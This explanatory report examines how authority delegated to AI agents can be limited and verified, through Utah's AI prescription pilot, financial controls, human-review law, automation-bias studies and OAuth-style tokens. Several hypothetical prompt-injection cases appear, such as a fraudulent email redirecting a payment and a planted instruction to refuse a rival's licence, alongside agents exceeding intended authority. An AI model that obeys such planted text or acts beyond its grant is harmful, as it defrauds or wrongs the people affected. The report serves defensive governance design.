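The agreement lets Doctronic authorize renewals "using its artificial intelligence technology", but the office later told the public that a licensed physician approves every renewal, either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the system. Approval by protocol looks much like a standing order, with software carrying it out instead of a nurse.

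The office describes the physician whose name appears on the renewal as an accountable practitioner. But in the agreement, the state licensing authority promises not to discipline a physician whose only reliance on the system is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, and the office requires malpractice insurance or self-insurance. The physician is still less accountable than a colleague who signs renewals in the ordinary way.

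The promise not to enforce the law also has limits. Under Sileno and colleagues' distinction between permission and power, an act that nobody will punish does not automatically have legal effect. The physician's name helps because the pharmacist receives an order from someone the law recognises as a prescriber. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the pilot continues partly because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

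The agreement requires Doctronic to log the system's decisions for reviewers but excuses it from the normal duty to create a medical record and make it available to each patient. A regulator could reconstruct why the system renewed a heart medicine, but the patient's own doctor might not learn of the renewal. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, lists stronger requirements on electronic records and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

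### Results and the current state of the pilot

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. A physician still had to approve every renewal at that stage. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

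The state then published results for the first five months. TechTarget reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either a first or a second physician thought so. This measure is lenient because the second physician's approval overrides the first's disagreement. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the office began an independent review. State officials reported in the slides for the medical board that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

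Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays later, less favourable figures, which journalists obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the system and raised safety concerns. The high agreement rates therefore describe only the requests that the system recommended for renewal, and most requests never led to a completed renewal. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines can have reached it by September.

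A physician and the system may also agree when both lack the same information. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose safe use depends on blood tests. The system can ask whether the patient has had the test, but the patient may not remember the result.

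The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that the state could still change or cancel it. The office acted within its powers when it left the board out, because it needed the professional licensing division's signature, not the board's. But it signed a medical authorization without hearing from the body that knows most about medical licensing. Officials have since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board. For a newer pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne creams, the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

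The original Doctronic agreement expired in October 2026. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions but must decide on each one. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which would require an extension. Utah has given similar permission for prescription renewals to two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. August AI's system is limited to stable adults and screens for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Here too, clinicians will check renewals beforehand until the company reaches a later phase.

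### One agent and one invoice

Financial controls rely less on professional licences than on preventing anyone from completing a payment alone, which accountants call separation of duties. In a typical accounts department, one employee enters an invoice, another approves it and a third releases the money. Any of them might be dishonest or careless, but stealing the money would require the others' help.

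Suppose a wholesaler lets one AI agent update supplier details, approve invoices and release payments. An email arrives with a $48,000 invoice from a real supplier and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the bank details, matches the invoice to an existing order, approves it and releases the payment. A fraudster wrote the email and owns the new bank account. The accounting system records four actions, all within the agent's permissions. An auditor will find an invoice, an approval and a payment, all in order, and may take a while to notice that the same agent handled every step.

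The wholesaler could let the agent enter invoices and propose payments but prevent it from changing bank details or releasing money. An employee would telephone the supplier on a number already on file before accepting the new account, and a treasurer would release the payment. The call would expose the fraudulent email before the wholesaler sent the $48,000.

American securities law requires public companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorization can cover many transactions in advance, so a person need not approve every payment. For example, the finance director could approve in advance every invoice below $5,000 that matches both an order and a delivery note, and an agent could then pay those invoices within the director's authority. That authorization would not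 cover a change of bank account. The company must also keep accurate books, so it needs to be able to trace each payment to its authorization.

The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, an industry group that develops open-source software for finance, applies the same idea to agents. No single agent should be able to complete a high-risk process from start to finish, and a person should approve operations above a set risk level. The company should build approval limits into the access system, not only into the agent's instructions. It should also log the agent's identity with each successful action, failed attempt and request for wider access. If agents shared a login, nobody could tell whether the same agent had both prepared and approved a payment.

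FINOS also suggests that several agents of different types take part in approving risky operations. This helps only if each agent's approval is required and the agents don't all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues' work on coding agents showed how an added agent can gain the same power as the first. Even if the wholesaler's payment needs two agents, both may rely on the same fraudulent email, so the approving agent should compare the new bank details with information that the first agent did not supply. Different people must also configure the two agents, because an administrator who controls both agents' settings can still complete a payment alone.

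### What American financial regulators have said

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority that a user gave them or meant to give them. It also mentioned agents that act without human approval, and chains of reasoning that make their actions hard to trace. It said firms should consider where to place a person in the process, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions.

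FINRA offered these as considerations and created no new duties. But brokerage firms already have to supervise their business and keep records, so an agent that places an unauthorized trade would raise questions under those rules. The wording about actual and intended authority is useful because the two can differ. The wholesaler's agent did only what its account allowed when it changed the bank details, but no manager had intended to let an email redirect $48,000.

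### How duties grow from assisting to acting

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of autonomy and argues that a financial institution must keep more evidence at each successive level. At the first level, a credit agent only retrieves an applicant's data. At the last, it approves or denies the loan. The same model could do both jobs, so the institution's duties depend on the model's authority rather than its capability. The levels might apply to the wholesaler's invoices as follows.

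| Level | What the agent does | What the wholesaler should be able to show later |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Finds the order that matches an invoice | Which documents it found |
| Recommend | Proposes that the company pay | Also why it proposed payment, and what the employee decided |
| Act with approval | Releases a payment that a treasurer has approved | Also who approved it, what they saw, and that the agent paid exactly that amount to that account |
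| Act autonomously | Approves and releases the payment | Also the general authorization it relied on, and enough of its inputs, settings and steps to reconstruct the decision |

Han calls any shortfall in this evidence the Verifiability Gap. If R is the verification that the delegated authority requires and V is the verification that the retained evidence makes possible, the gap is

G = max(0, R − V)

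An institution with more evidence than it needs has a gap of zero. A bank cannot calculate its own gap because the formula has no agreed units, but it can compare two arrangements. For example, moving an agent from recommending to acting raises R, which widens the gap unless the bank also keeps more evidence. The gap does not depend on whether the decision was right, since a bank may have refused a loan for good reasons that it can no longer demonstrate.

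In one of Han's experiments with credit data, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. Outside suppliers can cause the same problem by updating a model that a bank rents from them. Han therefore argues that an institution should reauthorize an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially.

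It seems reasonable to require more stored evidence from an AI agent than from a person. A loan officer can answer questions about a case, and a colleague can judge whether the answers fit the file, but an agent's explanation after the event may have little to do with how it reached its decision. Exact reproduction may still be too much to ask in every case. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision, and American lenders have always been able to rely on human judgement, provided that they can give a rejected applicant the specific reasons. Exact reproduction can also be misleading, because a system that refused everybody would pass the test. Han found that a credit system can reproduce its decisions perfectly while no longer distinguishing between applicants.

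The Utah pilot moves along the same scale, from acting with approval while a physician checks each renewal beforehand to acting autonomously once the checks come afterwards. The office has to approve that step, as Han would want. But the plan Utah approved also includes regularly updating the system's clinical guidelines and training it further on patients' outcomes. On Han's argument, a material change of that kind should lead to a new authorization, even if the list of medicines and the physician's name stay the same.

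## When does human approval make the decision a human one?

Suppose the licensing office no longer lets its agent write to the register alone. An official must press "approve" before a record changes from "pending" to "refused", and the log shows that official's name. The decision is formally the official's, but whether they actually made it depends on what they knew when they pressed the button and whether they could have done anything else.

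### Advising, approving and supervising

| Arrangement | In the licensing office | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides with advice | The agent recommends refusal; the official reads the file and enters a decision | The facts that matter, including any the agent left out | Reach a different conclusion |
| A person approves a prepared change | The agent fills in the refusal; the official approves or rejects it | The same facts, and exactly what the register will change | Reject or alter the change before it takes effect |
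| A person supervises many changes | The agent renews and refuses licences; a supervisor watches totals and reads a sample | The agent's criteria, and how often and in what way it goes wrong | Stop the agent, change its criteria and reverse its entries |

An official who approves a refusal drafted by an agent needs to know at least as much as one who starts with an empty form. In practice they often know less, because the agent has already reached a conclusion and agreeing takes one click. If overruling the agent means writing a paragraph for a manager, the software also steers the official towards agreeing.

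A supervisor makes real decisions, such as whether to run the agent at all, but hasn't decided a builder's application they have never seen. The main exception is when a rule requires no judgment, such as one that keeps every application at "pending" until the fee arrives.

### What an English court might ask

The rules against fettering and delegating a discretion explain why a public body needs a person in the process. In the same lecture, Sales says that using automation could be lawful if a human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data.

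Each condition can fail separately. A junior clerk who must refer every disagreement to a manager lacks authority, while a senior official who has never handled an insurance dispute may lack competence. A failure of the data condition is the easiest to miss. If the agent's summary includes the lapse in cover in March but omits the builder's letter about the bankrupt insurer, a conscientious official can read all of it and still not have considered all the relevant data.

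Drawing on the legal scholar Marion Oswald, Sales also suggests that courts should ask whether the person considered how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, which factors it leaves out, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction. An official can't work out the agent's accuracy from one builder's file, so the office has to measure it and tell the people who approve the agent's proposals.

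### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered when software has in effect decided before a person acts. The case, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, is the leading one on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

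A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give them one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Article 22 therefore prohibited the scoring unless an exception applied. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

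A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended heavily on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The same score could presumably fall outside Article 22 if banks often lent to people who had it. An institution therefore has to look at what officials do with its agent's output, even if it labels that output "advice".

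If officials follow 98% of an agent's refusals, the ruling gives a builder a good argument that the agent decided. The argument isn't conclusive, because officials should also follow good advice most of the time, and the court was concerned with a gap between two separate organisations. It is stronger where an outside vendor runs the agent and keeps its workings secret, as SCHUFA did.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber accounts, the records that determine whether its drivers can work, and fined the company nearly €825 million. *Automated decisions*, a summary by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber disputes this, saying in a news report carried by Euronext that fraud suspensions were usually brief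 and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but Mills & Reeve still described the existing version as the law a year later.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has since moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

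An organisation may generally make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

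That regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats refusing a licence as a decision with legal effect. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
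- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The supervisor in the licensing office would fail this test for every application outside the sample.

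Under the ICO's draft, a decision can still count as human when software applies a fixed rule that people set. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software turns the others away, the ICO regards the shop's staff as having made the decision to refuse them. An agent that weighs a builder's complaints is not applying a fixed rule.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. An office could therefore admit that its agent decides and offer every builder a proper review afterwards. That would be more honest than a token approval, though a builder whose licence the agent wrongly refused might have to stop work until the review was finished. Offering a review also wouldn't give the registrar the statutory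 power to let software decide, which is a separate question from data protection.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government innovation office (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that a public body may owe people human review even where these provisions do not apply. It says this review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

The details may still change. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define when a person is or is not meaningfully involved in a decision. Since 12 May 2026, the regulator has also had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) forecast the code for 2027 and noted that the guidance was still not final in mid-August. In October, the regulator asked for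 evidence about AI agents. According to the Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, with approval thresholds that match the risk.

Australia's new disclosure rule avoids part of the problem because it also covers significant decisions that a person makes with software as a key factor, so a human signature doesn't remove the duty to disclose. According to *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), from the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC), the rule covers a spreadsheet score that determines the order in which staff answer calls to a domestic violence hotline, but not a spreadsheet formula that calculates someone's age. The regulator still asked for views on a hypothetical agency whose staff decide on aged care after reading a chatbot's recommendations.

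### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The British regulator, the ICO, also looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers believed they were using the software only to support human decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In the report's case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager is trained to review them all. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same recruitment round can therefore include automated rejections even if a human decided which candidates succeeded.

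Those findings come from a regulator's enquiries, which cannot show how many mistakes the managers missed. Experiments can, because researchers plant the mistakes themselves.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The trial was small, but the second group scored lower despite having training, an average of more than twelve minutes per case and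 the freedom to ignore the advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with no responsibility for the result, so professional recruiters might follow biased recommendations less often.

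An older experiment comes closer to measuring how often specialists catch wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, 12 of which were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The radiologists had to choose among several categories, which is harder than noticing that an insurance certificate is still valid.

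None of these experiments involved officials approving changes to a register, so an institution shouldn't assume that the same percentages apply to its own reviewers. But the experiments undermine the assumption that a qualified person will notice a bad recommendation just because it is on the screen. Better agents may not solve this, because a reviewer who has approved 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. An office can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the queue, as long as the system keeps those errors out of the register.

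### Thirty-two seconds each

Suppose the licensing agent proposes 2,000 changes a day and three officials must approve them. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the time for each change would be

(3 × 8 × 3,600 seconds) / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

With a more realistic six hours of actual reviewing, the time per application falls to 32.4 seconds. In that time, an official would have to open the application, read the insurance certificate, look through the complaints and decide whether the agent had understood them. That may be enough time to confirm that a fee has arrived, but it seems too short to consider whether to take away a builder's livelihood.

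If a proper review takes five minutes, 2,000 changes a day need about 167 hours of work, or 28 officials each reviewing for six hours. The existing three could review 216 changes a day, about 11%. If 1% of the proposals are faulty and the officials catch half of those, ten wrong entries will reach the register every day, each with an official's name beside it.

Managers can do this calculation before they deploy an agent. A builder's lawyer can also request the figures for it, since the log probably shows how many approvals each official gave in an hour.

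### What an approval must show and bind

An approval needs to show what the person agreed to. Vuppala, writing in Biometric Update, proposes that the record state what the person saw and cover only that. In his example, an employee's confirmation names the agent, her account, one dashboard and one permitted action. The confirmation works once and expires if unused. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

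For a licence decision, the screen should show the builder's name and licence number, the current and proposed values, the agent's reasons, and the documents themselves, including any that weigh against the change. The system should generate the description of the change from the command it will carry out, because if the agent writes the description, the screen might read "refuse licence 4417" while the command refuses 4471. An approval tied to the exact command would not work for any other. An approval can also become outdated if the facts change before the system acts on it.

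The agent must not be able to give the approval itself, which an assistant working in a clerk's browser session could do. Vuppala writes that if the agent can click its own approve button, "the record means nothing". For risky requests, he would require something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential held on the person's own device) or a biometric check that a live person is present. The approved details should then go to a separate service, which makes the change without relying on any information from the agent.

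These measures show that a particular person approved a particular change, but not that the person thought about it. An official with 32 seconds per approval can still make 667 genuine passkey taps a day.

### Can a person stay involved at every step?

Two American officials disagreed about keeping humans involved in AI agents' work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop" and that his agency was taking that approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He would give the tools restricted privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back to staff.

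Rojas still saw a need to limit agents, and said he would not want to give one his own privileges. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal wanted the employees responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch". Such measures limit the damage an agent can do and help staff notice it. But they do little for a builder whose licence an agent mistakenly refuses if monitoring reveals the mistake only days later.

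The arithmetic supports Rojas if "every step" includes each document an agent opens and each search it runs. Phogat has the better case for entries that change somebody's status, particularly where the law calls for an official's judgement. Their positions are easier to reconcile if an institution has its reviewers check only those entries. If 150 of the 2,000 daily changes are refusals or call for discretion, three officials with six hours each would have just over seven minutes for each one.

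The office should itself set the criteria for choosing those 150 changes and apply them outside the agent. If the agent chooses, an application it wrongly classifies will never reach a person. The office should also check samples of the other 1,850. Under the British regulator's draft, those checks would not make the remaining decisions human ones unless the agent had only applied a rule that a person had already set.

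## How can a grant of authority be expressed so that systems can check it?

Suppose the legislature allows the licensing office to automate renewals, and the registrar puts this into effect by signing a document that lets an agent renew a licence if the builder's insurance certificate is valid and there are no open complaints. The document doesn't let the agent refuse anyone. The register's software can't apply a signed document, so when the agent requests a change to application 4417, the access check needs a grant, which is a machine-readable statement that a named agent may perform a stated action on a stated object.

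Most of what the office needs to write such a grant already exists, because web developers have long needed a safe way for one website to use another on a customer's behalf.

### How an access token works

OAuth is a widely used standard for expressing a grant of authority that systems can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of a traveller who wants an online calendar to show flights booked with an airline. If the traveller gave the calendar the airline password, the calendar could also cancel the flights, and the airline's log would attribute the cancellation to the traveller.

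With OAuth, the calendar sends the traveller to the airline's sign-in page. The traveller signs in there, so the calendar never receives the password, and agrees to let the calendar read the itinerary. The airline's authorization server, the program that issues permissions, returns a short code to the calendar. The calendar proves its identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which it then sends with every request.

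A common type of token is a short list of fields with a digital signature. The fields specify the program that will use the token, the person that program acts for, the system that should accept the token, what the token allows and when it expires. The receiving system uses the signature to confirm that the authorization server issued the list and that nobody has altered it. Other tokens are strings that contain none of this information, so the receiving system has to get it from the authorization server.

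*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent can take the calendar's place using existing standards. It recommends keeping all credentials away from the language model, so that text planted in a document can't cause the model to reveal them. It also says that the authorization server has to turn a click on "approve" in the agent's own window into a grant that other systems can verify, because the click alone isn't enough.

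An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it, as Crane discovered when an agent found one in an unrelated file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends short-lived tokens for this reason. NIST's *Back to the Future* also mentions an extension that requires the sender to prove it holds a particular private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

### Naming both the user and the agent

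If an agent uses a clerk's token, the register can identify only the clerk. Token exchange, a 2020 OAuth extension, can fix this. The agent sends the authorization server the clerk's token and its own credential. The server checks both and returns a new token whose "sub" (subject) field identifies the clerk and whose "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The register can then log that the agent made a change on the clerk's behalf.

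The office has to ask for a token that names both the clerk and the agent, since token exchange can also produce one that names only the clerk. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, South (2025) wants agents to stop impersonating users and to use tokens with both names. An older register may ignore the agent's name. South suggests placing a gateway in front of such systems. The gateway could log both identities and then pass on the single credential that the older system expects.

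None of this helps with an assistant working in a clerk's browser session, because it never needs a token of its own.

### One action on one object

Traditional OAuth tokens describe permission with short labels called scopes, such as "read" or "write". According to NIST, concern that these labels were too coarse led to a further extension, Rich Authorization Requests. It lets a program request permission with a structured description of what it wants to do. For application 4417, the resulting token might contain the following:

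```json
{
  "iss": "board-authorization-server",
  "sub": "registrar",
  "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent" },
  "aud": "licence-register",
  "exp": 1796655600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "licence_decision",
    "actions": ["renew"],
    "identifier": "application-4417",
    "basis": "registrar-delegation-12"
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this grant | In a typical broad "write" token |
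|---|---|---|
| iss | The board's authorization server issued it | The same |
| sub | The agent acts for the registrar | Whoever connected the agent |
| act | The renewals agent is making the request | Often missing |
| aud | Only the licence register should accept it | Perhaps every system in the office |
| exp | It expires at 15:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970 | Months away |
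| type | It concerns a decision on a licence | No equivalent |
| actions | The agent may renew, but not refuse | Any change |
| identifier | It covers application 4417 | Every application |
| basis | It refers to the document the registrar signed | No equivalent |

The office can put the registrar's rule into the authorization server, which then issues one of these tokens whenever an application meets the conditions. The registrar doesn't have to click to approve each one.

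Suppose a builder's certificate contains a planted instruction to refuse a competitor's application, number 4471. An agent with a "write" token could carry it out, but an agent with the token above could not, because that token covers neither refusals nor application 4471. The narrower token would not, however, stop the agent from renewing 4417 on the basis of a forged certificate. If the authorization server relies on the agent to report whether the certificate is valid, the server has no independent check against this.

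The extension also leaves each institution to define types such as "licence_decision". The register's developers have to write code that compares every command with the grant. If they instead accept any valid token, the description in the grant has no effect.

South and colleagues consider how to turn a person's instructions into fields like these. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, from limits on resources, such as a folder the agent may open. They would rely mainly on resource limits, since software can list resources and enforce a rule about each one. A language model could turn a plain-language instruction into draft rules, which the person would then correct and approve. This works well for folders, but a resource limit alone is too weak for a licence, because permission to write to application 4417 allows a refusal as well as a renewal. The registrar would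 also have to notice if the model mistranslated "no open complaints" as "no complaints this year".

### The overlap rule

A token can identify both a user and an agent, and their permissions may differ. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that a system check each action against the agent's own identity and against what somebody has delegated to it. In a simple version, an agent may perform only the actions that its own permissions and the user's current permissions both allow (A ∩ U, where A is the set of actions open to the agent and U is the set open to the user).

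Suppose a clerk asks the renewals agent for help:

A = {read file, correct address, renew licence}

U = {read file, correct address, waive late fee}

A ∩ U = {read file, correct address}

The agent can act for the clerk only where both have permission, so the clerk can't renew a licence by asking the agent to do it, and the agent can't use the clerk's permissions to waive a fee. If the register allowed anything that either of them could do, the clerk would gain the power to renew licences, which is the confused deputy problem again. A grant for a particular task narrows their shared permissions further. If the clerk has asked only for a corrected address, the agent should not be able to do anything else to the file.

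The user's permissions have to be current. If the clerk moves to another team and loses the right to correct addresses, the overlap shrinks to {read file}. The register will not detect this change if it relies on a list of permissions copied into the token last week.

Now suppose the IT administrator connects the agent. The administrator's account can make any change in the database, so U contains every action and the overlap is all of A, including "renew licence". The register will therefore accept renewals from the agent, although neither the administrator nor the agent has the right to decide them.

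Taking the overlap of two sets can only remove items. Access checks compare permissions, and an action can be in both sets simply because someone gave two accounts overly broad permissions. If the sets instead listed what each party had authority to decide, "renew licence" would be in neither, and so not in the overlap. The rule is still worth having because it stops an agent from exceeding the user's permissions, but it can't correct a mistake in those permissions.

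The rule is also hard to apply when an agent works for several people at once. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that a team shares. If the agent may do only what every member of the team may do, one junior member can make it nearly useless. If it may do whatever any member may do, the junior member gains the manager's permissions. An agent that runs overnight may have no user. OAuth lets it obtain a token in its own name, but then the calculation no longer includes U, and only the agent's own permissions limit it.

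### Passing on less

Suppose the renewals agent asks a second agent to read the insurance certificate. The second agent only needs to read that document, but if it receives the original token, it can also renew the licence.

The renewals agent could use token exchange to get a narrower token for the second agent from the authorization server. The server can then refuse a handoff that breaks the office's rules, but every handoff takes an extra request.

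Alternatively, the office could use credentials that their holders can restrict but not widen, such as Macaroons. These rely on a function, here called MAC, that combines a secret with a message to produce a code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. In simplified form, the issuer and the register share a secret K, and the issuer computes

T₀ = MAC(K, "read or renew application 4417")

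The renewals agent receives the message and T₀. Before passing them on, it adds a restriction and computes a new code:

T₁ = MAC(T₀, "read only")

It sends the second agent the original message, the restriction and T₁, but keeps T₀ to itself. When the second agent makes a request, the register repeats both calculations from K and checks that the result is T₁. The second agent could add another restriction, such as "certificate only", in the same way. To remove "read only", it would need T₀, which it cannot work out from T₁. South describes how this lets agents narrow a credential without contacting the issuer, but warns that cancelling credentials already passed down a chain is largely unsolved.

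*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like that of the three agents handling land records. An agent assigned only to summarise invoices sends a planted payment request to a finance agent, whose valid credential passes the payment service's check.

A "read only" restriction would have blocked the payment if the finance agent had to use the credential it received. If the agent had its own login with the right to make payments, it could have ignored the restricted credential. The payment service would therefore have to check both the login and the credential, and apply the overlap rule too.

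Somebody also has to choose the right restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems in which a model selects the permissions that seem to fit a task, and cryptography then stops later agents from expanding them. If the model includes "renew" when the task only called for "read", the cryptographic checks will still accept "renew" as authorized.

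### Four proposals compared

South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to the one that already identifies a user. An agent-ID token would describe the agent, including what it can't do. The user would sign a delegation token that links the user's token to the agent's and states the task, the limits and the expiry date. An outside service could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, who the agent was acting for and what that person had allowed.

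In the paper's example, an agent that can only read text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. It misses a specialist's video and gives the doctor an incomplete recommendation. A portal with information about the agent's limits could have prompted a person to watch the video. The design assumes that users are entitled to delegate whatever they sign for. That assumption is reasonable when a traveller delegates access to a calendar, but much less safe when an employee delegates access to a public register.

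South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation is a guide to existing tools and their gaps, not a proposal for a single new protocol. It concludes that current standards work well when an agent uses several tools within one organisation while a user is present, but less well when agents act hours later, cross into other organisations or recruit further agents. On this assessment, the licensing office has one of the easier cases because it controls the agent, the authorization server and the register.

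Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, object to putting so much into a token because its contents are fixed once the server issues it. In their approach, called compositional authorization, an institution keeps its existing access rules and adds a layer of rules about delegation. The system stores relationships, for example that an officer handles application 4417 and has delegated renewals to an agent, and checks them at each request. If a manager reassigns the application, the agent loses access at the next check, and no one has to replace a token. Delegations can also carry conditions, such as being valid only on secure hardware.

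Ibrahim and Li take their idea of delegation from contract law, where one party hands a duty to another, as when a builder subcontracts the plumbing. This model fits a registrar awkwardly, because a registrar who delegates renewals passes on a power to change somebody's legal position, and a statute may forbid that delegation. Ibrahim and Li's system can enforce a delegation precisely without testing whether the person who made it held that power.

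*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Its Authority Protocol starts from a versioned record of who may act for an organisation, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. The same record governs a finance director and an AI agent. The paper describes an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it", so an agent can act only under a grant from someone who already has authority in the record. The grant names that person and the version of the record, and states whether the agent may delegate further. For each payment, the system issues a single-use credential that is valid only for that payment's exact details.

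In a licensing office, such a record would list only the registrar as having authority to renew licences. A grant from the IT administrator would fail because the administrator has no authority to pass on. The overlap rule can't catch such a grant, because it compares what accounts can do. However, the protocol concerns payments, and five executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, wrote the paper. The same problem also arises with the authority record, since anyone who can edit it can make themselves a registrar.

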